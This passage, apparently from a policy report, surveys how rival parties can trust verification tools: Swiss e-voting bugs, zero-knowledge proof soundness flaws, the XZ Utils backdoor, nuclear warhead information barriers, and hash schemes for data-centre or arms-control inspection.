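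Later in March 2019, Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reported that the same researchers had found a second error. In many proofs of this kind, the prover commits to some numbers, the checker asks a random question about them, and the prover answers. To avoid needing a live checker, the program computes the question by hashing the prover's numbers. The Swiss program left some of the numbers out of the hash, so a cheating prover could work out the question and answer first, then choose the missing numbers to fit. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that a server could use this to turn valid votes into nonsense and still pass the check that it had decrypted them correctly. Officials might still wonder where the invalid votes had come from.

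New South Wales, Australia, was holding an election at the time with other Scytl software, which had one of the flaws that the researchers had just described in the Swiss system. The New South Wales code was not open to public review, and Haines and colleagues think the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election if Switzerland had not published its code.

### Withdrawal and return

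Swiss Post's system was not available for the national vote in May 2019, and no version ran in that October's federal elections. The supplier therefore suffered consequences even though nobody had proved bad intent. This is mildly encouraging for deterrence, but losing a contract matters more to a company than losing a verification tool would to a government that intended to cheat.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* record the slow return of online voting. In June 2019, the government dropped its plan to make online voting a regular option. In December 2020, it ordered that the trials be redesigned to be more transparent and to involve independent experts more closely. Swiss Post published the main components of its new system from early 2021 and offered rewards for finding flaws. The first official examination, in April 2022, found that the system had improved greatly but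 needed further changes, some of them substantial. Three cantons could offer online voting again, using the new system, from June 2023.

Swiss Post's *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system* lists the findings from 2021 to 2023 that the company rated as highly serious:

| Date | Found by | What an attacker might have done | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Thomas Haines | Learn which codes were possible, as a step towards misleading voters | €7,500 |
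| June 2021 | Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry | Find out how people had voted | €40,000 |
| September 2021 | Ruben Santamarta | Tamper with the election setup through an infected USB drive | €15,000 |
| October 2021 | Swiss Post's staff, following up work by the official examiners | Invalidate a vote without the voter noticing | None |
| August 2023 | Florian Moser | Make a server carry out a command twice, though other safeguards prevented this | €10,000 |

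*Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Swiss Post had paid about €246,000 in total and was offering up to €230,000 for a single flaw. That summer, it invited hackers to attack a copy of the system for almost three weeks and switched off some network defences for 20 selected testers. According to *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026), Swiss Post received 85 reports and confirmed six. The most serious flaw could have disrupted the voting server but not altered votes. Swiss Post says nobody has found a critical flaw in the new system, though it decides which flaws count as critical.

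Swiss Post rejects most reports to its bug bounty programme. In an early round for invited researchers, it accepted 24% of them (*Results from the private bug bounty programme*). In three months in the summer of 2025, it received 103 reports and rejected 84. Five led to improvements in the code, and 14 were still under review (*Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025*, 2025). A verification tool with a similar programme would need staff to read perhaps 15 or 20 reports for every useful one.

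In March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes, Swissinfo (2026) reported. It was the worst failure since the redesign, but no one has shown that the published code had much to do with it. IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026) says that the federal authorities blamed the handling of the USB sticks used for decryption and saw no sign of a fault in the system. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) questioned whether the cause was a glitch or sabotage. If a similar failure happened in a data centre, the inspector would have no evidence and no easy way to tell whether the host had been careless or had destroyed the keys on purpose.

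Basel's trials were still suspended when five other cantons voted online on 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus*. Blick's *Le vote électronique revient à Neuchâtel* reported that about 222,000 people, or 4% of the Swiss electorate, were eligible to vote online that day. The government has allowed the system to be used again, but only as a limited trial.

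### Valid proofs of false statements

The shuffle proof is a kind of *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The host of a data centre might one day use one to show that a training run stayed under an agreed limit without revealing anything about the model. So far, people have used zero-knowledge software mainly for cryptocurrencies, where a forged proof can be worth millions of dollars.

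A good proof system has three properties. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of proving a false statement. In an arms agreement, this protects the inspector. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always prove a true statement. *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, which protects the host.

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 flaws reported between 2018 and 2024 in software for the most widely used type of zero-knowledge proof. Of these, 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and 3 leaked secret data. If verification tools followed the same pattern, nearly all their flaws would help a dishonest host fool the inspector. But the pattern may partly reflect where people looked, since a flaw that lets thieves create money attracts more attention than a small leak.

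Chaliasos and colleagues traced 99 of the 141 flaws to the way programmers had translated programs into *constraints*, the equations that a prover's numbers must satisfy to prove that a program ran correctly. If a constraint is missing, a dishonest prover can change a number and the proof will still pass. Constraints were missing or inadequate in 95 of the 99 cases. In 34 of the 99, programmers had translated ordinary program logic wrongly. In 25, they had failed to restrict the inputs, often because they assumed that another part of the system would do it. In 14, the program computed a value correctly but did not require the prover to show that it was correct.

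A missing constraint could have let thieves empty Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments private. The auditing firm zkSecurity explains that in 2019 a programmer had typed `=`, which only assigns a value, instead of `<==`, which also adds the constraint.

Ordinary testing doesn't catch such mistakes, because an honest run still gives the right answer and a valid proof. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenVM, one of several systems that can prove that almost any program ran correctly. OpenVM splits certain numbers into a low part, from 0 to 255, and a high part, from 0 to 15, so that the number equals the low part plus 256 times the high part. The programmers left out the check that the high part is below 16. The number 4,095 should split into 255 and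 15, but a cheat could replace the 15 with 31. OpenVM would then calculate with 8,191 and still produce a valid proof.

To find these flaws, researchers have started to write programs that change the prover's numbers partway through a run and check whether the system still accepts the proof. *Arguzz* (2025) used this method, along with tests on unaltered runs, to find 11 previously unknown flaws in three mature systems that had already been audited. Three of the flaws broke soundness, and one of those earned a $50,000 bounty. In August 2026, *Lie to Me* reported 13 flaws in four sets of tools for writing proofs. Seven of the flaws affected soundness, and the developers fixed all but one of those seven.

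Wen and colleagues' program, BEAK, is more targeted. It uses the rules of the programming system to work out where constraints should be, then tampers with the numbers there. In November 2026, the team reported 14 new flaws in six leading systems, all since patched. In a test on 37 known flaws, BEAK found 25 and Arguzz found five. That is a big improvement, but BEAK missed about a third of the known flaws, so a clean result would be far from conclusive. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), which studied six tools and surveyed 48 practitioners, likewise calls current defences "useful but incomplete".

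Criminals took a long time to exploit this kind of software. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack by 2024. In February 2026, thieves drained a cryptocurrency service called Veil. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* describes this as the first known malicious attack. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) explains that another service, FoomCash, lost $2.26 million through the same error. Two constants in the program that checked the proofs should have been different but were the same, so anyone could forge a proof. The programs ran on public blockchains, where anyone could read the constants before the thefts.

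Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a forged proof looks the same as a genuine one and the data behind it are secret. The cryptocurrency Zcash had a flaw, discovered in 2018, that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins, and nobody knows whether anyone used it. An inspector who discovered such a flaw in a verification tool would have to doubt every proof the host had supplied.

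Programmers also repeat one another's mistakes. In 2025, zkSecurity described a flaw in a proof program on the Solana blockchain. The program's developers had left a value out of a hash, much as the Swiss programmers had six years earlier. Solana's operators disabled the program and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### What it took for readers to find the flaws

The best-known failure of public code is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library. A computer could test its connection to a server by sending a short message, along with the message's length, and asking for the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the actual message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the byte plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. A verification device with this flaw could have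 leaked its signing key to the host.

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's public code from the start of 2012 until April 2014. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Companies that relied on the library could have paid somebody to read it, but each could leave the job to the others. Two teams of professional security researchers, at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon, eventually found the flaw. Afterward, large technology companies set up a fund to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

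Closed code can hide a backdoor for longer, as the database program InterBase shows. From about 1994, it contained a built-in account with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". Anyone who knew them could take control of an InterBase database over a network. The account was there for the program's own use and apparently not for spying. InterBase's owner, Borland, published the source code in July 2000, and a programmer working on an open-source successor discovered the account that December. It had survived about six years in closed code and five months in public. However, a user name and password written into the program are much easier to spot than a missing constraint, so this case is weak evidence about deliberately disguised backdoors.

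Money helps explain who reads code, but it didn't guarantee that reviewers in Switzerland would find flaws. Official auditors had examined sVote before its release, and as far as Haines and colleagues know, none of them noticed the trapdoor in the shuffle proof. The program contained a safe way to generate the public numbers but never used it, and the code was so convoluted that the auditors apparently didn't realise this. Scytl had also supplied a formal proof of security, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound. The outside researchers worked for universities and a nonprofit, and they examined only a small part of the code.

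Since then, Switzerland has combined paid examiners with volunteers and bounty hunters. The official examiners review the software again when it changes, and a report for the Swiss Federal Chancellery describes a schedule of releases and reviews that ran throughout 2025. The examiners' work led to one of the five serious findings in the table, and outsiders reported the other four. Better documentation probably helped both groups, because a reader can't recognise a missing check without knowing what the program is supposed to check.

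Having time for review before use also made a difference. The new Swiss system was public for more than two years before a canton used it in a federal vote, and four of the five serious findings came during that period. The operators of Veil and FoomCash relied on their proofs to protect money before anyone had checked the constants, so the first people to act on the error could steal it. These cases fit the models of flaw discovery, in which auditors do much better when they can finish before the tool is used. Voting officials could wait because they still had paper ballots. Two governments in a hurry to slow an AI race might not have as good a substitute.

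Disclosure rules affect who will take part. In 2019, Swiss Post asked researchers to sign an agreement that barred them from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the system's owners about it. Lewis and colleagues never signed up, and used a copy of the code from an unofficial source. Under the current rules in Swiss Post's *FAQ*, the company may take up to 90 days to analyse a serious report. The finder can then publish the flaw, and Swiss Post itself discloses every confirmed flaw. The 90-day limit is longer but harder to abuse, because the company can't extend it by sending another message.

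### Who may change the code

Open projects often let strangers contribute code as well as read it, which gives a saboteur a way in. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of file-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023, Tan was publishing new versions of the software.

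In February 2024, Tan released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it altered the program that handles remote logins so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine. Tan had hidden most of the harmful code in what looked like damaged files for testing the compression. The instructions that activated it were in the package that people downloaded but not in the public source code, so even a careful reader of that code would have missed them.

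Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, before most Linux users had received the new version. He was measuring the speed of another program and noticed that logins took half a second longer than expected. He could trace the delay to its cause within days partly because so much of the software involved was open source, but he was not auditing XZ Utils and might easily have ignored the delay.

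This backdoor was clearly deliberate, since its author went to great lengths to hide it. Yet being exposed seems to have done the culprit little harm, because an anonymous contributor who gets caught loses only a false name. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, although many experts suspect a government.

The parties to an AI agreement can avoid much of this danger, because publishing code doesn't oblige them to accept changes from strangers. Outsiders could report flaws and suggest fixes, but only named engineers from each side could change the tool. If every change needed approval from both sides, a saboteur couldn't gain control by wearing down one volunteer. The parties could also ban files that reviewers can't read, such as Tan's supposed test data. An engineer on one side could still submit an innocent-looking flaw like Åkesson's, but the other side could catch it before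 it reached the tool, and would know which government had vouched for the engineer.

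## How have arms-control parties checked each other's equipment?

Even if two governments jointly controlled a tool's code, each would still have to trust the equipment that ran it. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. Under an agreement to dismantle warheads, foreign inspectors need to confirm that the object entering the dismantling plant is a real warhead, but the owner won't let them look inside.

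### How an information barrier works

Each isotope of plutonium and uranium gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector beside a sealed container can therefore confirm that weapons material is inside by recording a *spectrum*, a count of the gamma rays that arrive at each energy. But the spectrum also depends on the amount, composition and arrangement of that material, so a rival could use it to work out details of the bomb's design.

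An information barrier lets the inspector learn the answer without seeing the spectrum:

1. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. The electronics measure the pulses and build up the spectrum.
3. A processor compares the spectrum with a standard that both sides have agreed.
4. A green light comes on if the object passes and a red light if it fails, and the device erases the spectrum.

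The standard can take two forms. An *attribute* system checks general properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. A *template* system compares the object with a recording of a reference warhead of the same type, which the inspector might pick at random from a deployed missile. Template checks work with simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but the recording is secret, and the parties have to store it where neither can alter it.

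The barrier brings authentication and certification into conflict because it hides signs of tampering along with the bomb's secrets. A green light looks the same whether the processor computed the result or a hidden switch turned it on. Inspectors would normally test an instrument on samples unknown to its maker. But MacArthur and colleagues point out that the samples here are kilograms of weapons material in the host's own building, so it is hard to see how anyone could put one in the device without the host knowing which one it was. The inspector also cannot count on taking the device apart afterwards, because the host may refuse to release it once it has handled secret data.

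### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began planning how the agency could permanently monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including plutonium still in the form of bomb parts. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo recount in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) that the experts reviewed every available way of measuring plutonium and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

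The experts settled on an information barrier that checked three attributes. The object had to contain plutonium, the plutonium had to have no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and its mass had to be above an agreed minimum. They built and demonstrated a prototype. According to Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), a system that American researchers developed for the initiative measured six attributes and needed five computers.

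The experts considered two ways to assure the inspectors that nobody had tampered with the equipment. The agency could build it and let the two countries review it, but a review might take 18 months. Or the countries could build several copies, and the agency could take one away to examine while keeping the others under seal. The experts thought the second option more workable, but the question was still open when the initiative ended in 2002.

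The initiative ended for political reasons before anyone had to answer that question. The Americans wanted to submit whole bomb cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the agency failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. In their final report, the experts said they had found no technical problem that would prevent verification. Outsiders couldn't judge this because the report and its technical annexes were still confidential eight years later.

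Russian visitors once watched an American information barrier measure a classified object. The United States had certified the device for the occasion, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it, according to a note in Glaser, Barak and colleagues' *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020). Glaser and colleagues add that nobody had yet successfully authenticated any information barrier.

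### Sandia's sealed box

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a template system called TRIS between 1999 and 2001. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) ranked protecting the host's secrets above giving the inspector confidence, and concluded that the host must supply the equipment. The engineers therefore had to give the inspector ways to check equipment that a rival had built.

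The box is a welded steel case holding two identical computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer reads the detector and handles the secret data, while the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They exchange signals by light through pinholes in the plate, and once secret data are present, only numbers that stand for fixed messages can cross. A red computer that hasn't been tampered with therefore can't send a spectrum across by accident, although a rigged one might still leak data slowly through its choice of messages.

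To check the software, the inspector types in a number. Each computer computes a hash of this number and all its software, and the inspector compares the hash with the one from an identical machine known to be sound. If the inspector chooses a new number each time, the box can't repeat a stored answer. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the box uses both to make the key that signs the template. Neither side can work out the key from its own number, and the key disappears when the power goes off. A scanner then examines the case for drilled holes and confirms its identity from the random pattern of metal crystals in the welds.

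Nine years later, Sandia's own engineers described several weaknesses in the design (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010, *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*). The part that sorted the pulses by energy sat outside the protected case. One programmable chip also held data that the software check didn't cover, so a host could have altered that chip and the inspector would still have seen a perfect match.

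The new version put the sorting part inside the case and extended the check to the chip. The manufacturer's tools for reading the chip were too hard to authenticate, so the engineers wrote their own. They also tried a faster way to inspect the case, in which a camera records how the metal cools after a flash of heat. This method found all but the smallest of their carefully repaired test holes within seconds. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes a later model that keeps the two-computer layout but rearranges the case and updates the electronics, partly to make both sides' checks easier.

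### A joint design by Britain and Norway

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to develop an information barrier together. They agreed on one design and each built a prototype, as Hoibraten (2011) describes. Because Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, any weapons secrets that reached the Norwegians could have put both countries in breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To keep weapons data out of the project, the first prototypes were designed to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of plutonium.

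Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the project, write that the device consisted of separate modules made from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data. Norwegian reviewers had advised designers to prefer simple, familiar technology and to let the other side take the equipment apart completely.

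The next version measured real plutonium and checked whether the ratio of two isotopes met an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on samples in the order of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The team then improved the calculations and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

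The team also wrote the software twice, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but a compiler has to translate for the machine. The other was in assembly language, which is tedious to read but corresponds closely to the machine's own instructions. The Ada version is easier for an inspector to understand, but the inspector has to trust a more complicated translator. The countries published the software and circuit diagrams on the project's website.

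Both governments described the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. One reason had emerged in a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, where Norwegians played the inspectors. The British hosts wouldn't tell them how the warhead container was built, or enough about the building. The inspectors couldn't judge whether the host might fool the detector from outside, so they never settled on a plan for using it. Publishing the device's design wouldn't have solved this, because the missing information was about the building and container.

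Britain and Norway are also close allies. Their project is good evidence that engineers from two countries can design such a device without exchanging secrets, but weaker evidence that rivals would accept one.

### A prototype for strangers to attack

The idea of showing inspectors everything is older than both open prototypes. American design guidelines written by Geelhood (2001) called for commented source code, build instructions and copies of the compilers. But designers typically didn't publish their prototypes in detail, and *Information barrier experimental*, a 2018 journal paper, gives this as one reason people found them hard to trust. The paper describes a device that Princeton researchers built so that a wide range of experts could look for its vulnerabilities.

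In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser describe hardware built around the Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer board that can measure an electrical signal 125 million times a second. The board can read pulses almost directly from the detector, so an inspector has several fewer components to check. A second board, designed at Princeton, supplies the detector's high voltage and connects the buttons and lights. The parts cost about $700, including $260 for the Red Pitaya.

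The board runs Linux. A small C++ program collects the pulses, and Python scripts do most of the analysis. To compare two spectra, the software calculates the share of gamma rays below each energy in both spectra, then finds the largest difference between the shares, called the distance. If 40% of the template's gamma rays fall below some energy and 41.6% of the object's do, and the difference is smaller at every other energy, the distance is 0.016. The core of this test takes only five lines of code.

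In a trial, the researchers used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine object. The fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby, which added about 7% to the count. They took 50 one-minute measurements of each. The genuine object's measurements had an average distance of 0.004 from the template and the fake's had 0.016, each with a spread of about 0.003, so a threshold of 0.010 separated them reliably. This was an easier task than telling a warhead from a dummy that experts had built to imitate it.

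Kütt and colleagues hoped that others would use the device to compare methods and to hold contests like the Underhanded C Contest, with hardware as well as software. They published their own code and circuit diagrams, but the Red Pitaya board's circuits and the high-voltage module remained proprietary, so they considered the board a temporary solution. Someone could have hidden a backdoor in these unpublished parts.

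### Why use a computer from the 1980s?

Two of the researchers then went back to much older hardware. Kütt and Glaser built their next prototype around an Apple IIe home computer and its processor, the MOS 6502, which dates from the 1970s. Their survey of earlier systems shows how much simpler it was:

| System | Processor speed | Underlying software |
|---|---|---|
| American system for the Trilateral Initiative | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
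| Second version of TRIS | 133 MHz | DOS |
| UK–Norway device | 16 MHz | Purpose-built |
| Princeton device with the Red Pitaya | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton device with the Apple IIe | 1 MHz | The Apple's built-in program |

A weak processor is easier to trust because it has little spare capacity. The prototype's program is about 4,000 bytes long and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. Anyone adding a secret routine would have to hide it in a program short enough for an inspector to read in full, and make it run on a slow machine without a noticeable delay.

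The processor's age also makes a backdoor unlikely, because a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have anticipated a nuclear inspection device designed 40 years later. The chip has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Enthusiasts have photographed it, traced its entire circuit and built a working copy out of individual transistors, so an inspector knows exactly what a genuine one should look like.

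The old computer was powerful enough for the job. It sorted 262,144 gamma rays into 12 energy ranges in two to three minutes, then calculated

$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$

where $M_i$ is the number of gamma rays measured in range $i$ and $T_i$ is the number in the template. If the template has 20,000 in some range and the object has 20,400, that range adds 8 to the total. The researchers used cobalt-60 again as the genuine object and cobalt-60 with weak caesium-137 as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and a threshold of 100 clearly separated the two. Glaser and colleagues later applied the same calculation to 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, with a stricter threshold of 30, and the ball matched its template every time.

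They also moved the secret template from electronic memory onto a punched card. The host publishes a hash of the card so that inspectors can confirm at every visit that it is the same one. If the card held only the template's 12 numbers, an inspector could hash every likely list of numbers and look for a match, so the card also has room for 208 arbitrary bits. To reveal part of the template later, the host can lay a mask with holes over the card.

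Old hardware doesn't remove every doubt, because the argument from age applies only to the processor, not to the newer parts on the added circuit boards. Manufacturers also still produce the 6502, so a given chip may not be old, and a dishonest host could put a modern chip in an old casing. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to check the chip's circuit with powerful X-ray microscopes or confirm its age directly.

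The approach would also be far too slow for a device that records a data centre's traffic. Even if a 6502 could process one byte per clock cycle, which it can't, a single 400-gigabit cable would need 50,000 of them. Designers could still copy the principle by leaving out every function the device doesn't need.

### Taking some units apart

Inspectors can also check equipment without relying on a code review. The Trilateral experts preferred a simple form of random selection, which MacArthur and colleagues develop into a full procedure. The parties design the device together, and the host certifies several identical units. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes one or more others home to dismantle. The remaining units stay under joint seal as spares. The host has little reason to object, because the units that leave the country have never been near a warhead.

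Suppose the host supplies ten units, one of which it has altered, and the inspector dismantles three. The chance that the altered unit is among the three is 30%. That sounds low, but the altered unit helps the host only if the inspector happens to choose it for the measurement, and the chance of that is just 10%. The host can improve its odds by altering more units, but then it is also more likely to get caught:

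| Altered units out of ten | Chance that the inspector dismantles one | Chance that the host gets to use one without getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |

By the earlier deterrence calculation, altering one unit is worthwhile only if the gain from cheating is more than three times the loss from exposure, and altering two only if it is more than four times the loss. Dismantling more units makes exposure more likely, but the 10% chance that a single altered unit ends up in use falls only if the host supplies more units to choose from.

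The figures hold only if the inspector would recognise an altered unit after taking it apart, which may not be true of a change inside a modern chip, and if nobody swaps or alters a unit after the selection. The inspector must guard the chosen unit inside the host's facility until the measurement is over. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that people often propose it without understanding the practical details well.

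### Letting each side supply part of the device

The two sides can also each supply part of the device. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) proposes building it from simple modules that pass data in only one direction, so a processor near the end of the chain can't send back a command that changes how the detector works. If the two sides supply alternate modules, each controls what goes into the other's modules and sees what comes out.

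The proposal responds to changes in commercial detectors that have made older methods less useful. Twenty years earlier, the parties might have accepted an ordinary commercial model. Polack and colleagues explain that most now have wireless connections and smartphone interfaces, which a host would be unlikely to allow near a warhead. Manufacturers also often keep the embedded code secret.

Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, divide TRIS's red computer itself between the two sides. The host supplies the hardware, and the inspector supplies the *firmware*, the program built into it. Each side also brings its own black computer to receive the result. The host can be confident that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter because it made the hardware, and the inspector can be confident about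 the calculation because it wrote the program.

This is still a design concept, and each side could misuse the part it supplies. The host could supply hardware that runs the inspector's program incorrectly under certain conditions. The inspector could write a program that encodes secrets in the results, although it could leak very little if the host limits the output to pass or fail. The two sides would therefore still have to examine each other's contributions, but for a narrower range of tricks.

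### Testing with random settings

Programmers often look for bugs by *fuzz testing*, feeding a program random inputs to see whether it misbehaves. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to radiation detectors. The inspector measures a known source many times with random settings before handing the device to the host. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the same sequence. If the host has changed the software, some of the results should differ.

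Host countries have had realistic opportunities to tamper with inspection equipment. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed inspectors to bring simple neutron counters to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The inspecting country had to send the equipment 30 days in advance, the host could partly disassemble it for eight hours with the inspectors present, and it stayed in the host's storage between inspections. The inspectors' checks mostly confirmed that the detectors responded to a test source.

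Radioactive decay is random, so two honest measurements never match exactly. For each pair of spectra, the researchers calculated

$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(p_j - p'_j)^2}{p_j + p'_j}$

where $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the counts in channel $j$ before and after the host had the device, and $J$ is the number of channels, 1,024 in this case. The result should be close to 1 if only chance separates the two spectra. A much larger value raises an alarm.

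They tested two attacks, both hidden in a shared software library that the device's program used, so a hash of the program itself would not have revealed either one. In the first attack, the library duplicated about 10% of the gamma rays whenever the clock showed a time between 2 and 3 p.m., when the inspection was due, which would let the host keep about a tenth of the warhead's material. The random settings included clock times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third of the tests should have triggered the attack. Alarms were raised by 38 of 100 measurements, and by none on the untouched device.

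The second attack compared the total count with the expected number, then added or removed gamma rays to bring the total closer to that number. Random changes to the detector's settings altered the count and triggered the attack, and 70 of 100 measurements raised an alarm. The researchers had to set a higher alarm threshold this time, probably because the detector had drifted between the two sequences. Even so, one measurement on the untouched device exceeded the new threshold, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

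A narrower trigger would be harder to catch. If the first attack had worked for only one minute in the three-hour range, testing at 100 random times would have had about a 43% chance of hitting that minute. A host could also make the attack depend on plutonium, and the researchers would never have triggered it because they tested only with caesium. Inspectors could test with plutonium instead, but it is much harder to transport and handle.

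Vavrek and colleagues also expect fuzz testing to be less useful for information barriers, which typically reveal only one to six bits of output. If the inspector sees only a green light, a tampered device and an unaltered one can give the same result in every test. The method may suit a data-centre device better, because the inspector could feed it random traffic and check every hash it produced.

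### Open Skies, where rivals inspected the sensors together

No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. Polack and colleagues count only one radiation detector ever used under treaties limiting nuclear weapons, the simple neutron counter in New START. Parties to other agreements have more experience checking each other's equipment.

The Treaty on Open Skies took effect in 2002 and allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take pictures. It limited how much detail the sensors could show, so that ordinary cameras, for example, could resolve objects no smaller than about 30 centimetres. The treaty also required that the sensors be commercially available to all members, so no country could use a secret design.

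Before a country could use a new aircraft or sensor, it had to invite the other members to certify it. Their experts examined the equipment on the ground and during test flights over calibration targets, and checked that the images were no sharper than the treaty allowed. The country to be observed could inspect the aircraft again before each mission, and its representatives flew on board. Any member could obtain copies of the images.

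In September 2018, Russia presented a new aircraft with digital cameras, the Tu-214ON, to experts from more than 20 countries. The American delegation refused to sign the certification. Russian officials complained that the Americans had given no technical reason and cited instructions from Washington. Within days, the United States approved the aircraft.

A joint inspection can therefore produce broad agreement among experts without binding their governments. This one may still have made the American refusal harder to sustain, because experts from many other countries had examined the same aircraft and were ready to sign. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, mainly because of disputes over where aircraft could fly and what would happen to the data.

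The sensors were easier to certify than an information barrier would be, because the observed country was allowed to see the images and could check directly that they contained only what the treaty permitted. With an information barrier, the inspector never sees the measurements.

### Shared software for detecting nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensor stations. The stations sign their data digitally, and the organisation passes the data to member states along with its own analysis. It also gives national data centres a free software package so that countries with little expertise can analyse the signals themselves. Sandia has published part of the code it wrote to modernise the American data centre.

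Member states don't have to trust any of this software, because they have the original data. A government that suspects the Vienna analysis missed an explosion can run its own program on the same signals. Universities can compare the result with recordings from their own seismometers. The published code helps explain why two analyses differ, but these checks depend mainly on the shared data.

A verification tool in a data centre is more like an information barrier, because the inspector can't have the original traffic and so depends much more on the tool that processes it.

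### Two hash functions, so that neither side has to trust the other's

In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry (2025) proposes a scheme that deals with distrust of the cryptography itself. The United States and Russia would give every warhead a digital "passport". Whenever a country moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead, it would add an entry to the passport and send the other country a hash of the entry, with a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules. At agreed intervals, each side could ask the other to reveal parts of selected entries, then check them against the hashes it already had.

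If one country could find two different entries with the same hash, it could send the hash now and choose later which entry to reveal. Each side might suspect the other's standard hash function of containing a backdoor that makes this possible. The scheme therefore uses one function from each country and joins the results:

$H(x) = H_{US}(x)\,\|\,H_{RU}(x)$

The symbol $\|$ means that the second hash follows directly after the first. $H_{US}$ is the American function SHA-256, and $H_{RU}$ is a Russian function from 1994. To substitute a false entry, a cheat would need two entries whose hashes match under both functions. Even if Russia had a secret way to produce matching hashes with its own function, the substitution would still show up in the SHA-256 hash.

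The Russian function's successor is Streebog, whose S-box has the hidden structure that its designers never adequately explained. Perry notes that the parties could easily switch to it. The Americans could accept Streebog as protection against false entries without settling the argument about its S-box, because their own function would also protect against them.

Joining two hashes prevents substitution if either function is sound, but it keeps the contents secret only if neither function leaks. If the Russian function had a hidden weakness that revealed part of its input, Russia could exploit it in the Russian half of every American hash, however strong the other half was. To guard against this, the parties would need to combine the functions differently.

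The double hash also makes the proofs slow to generate. Each one took about 33 minutes on a rented server, after more than four minutes of preparation. Checking a proof took about 23 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the highest volume considered, a country would need about 260 such servers to keep up. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would require far less computation, since SHA-256 alone needs about 200 times as many constraints for a comparable step. But the scheme's designers wanted functions the two governments already used.

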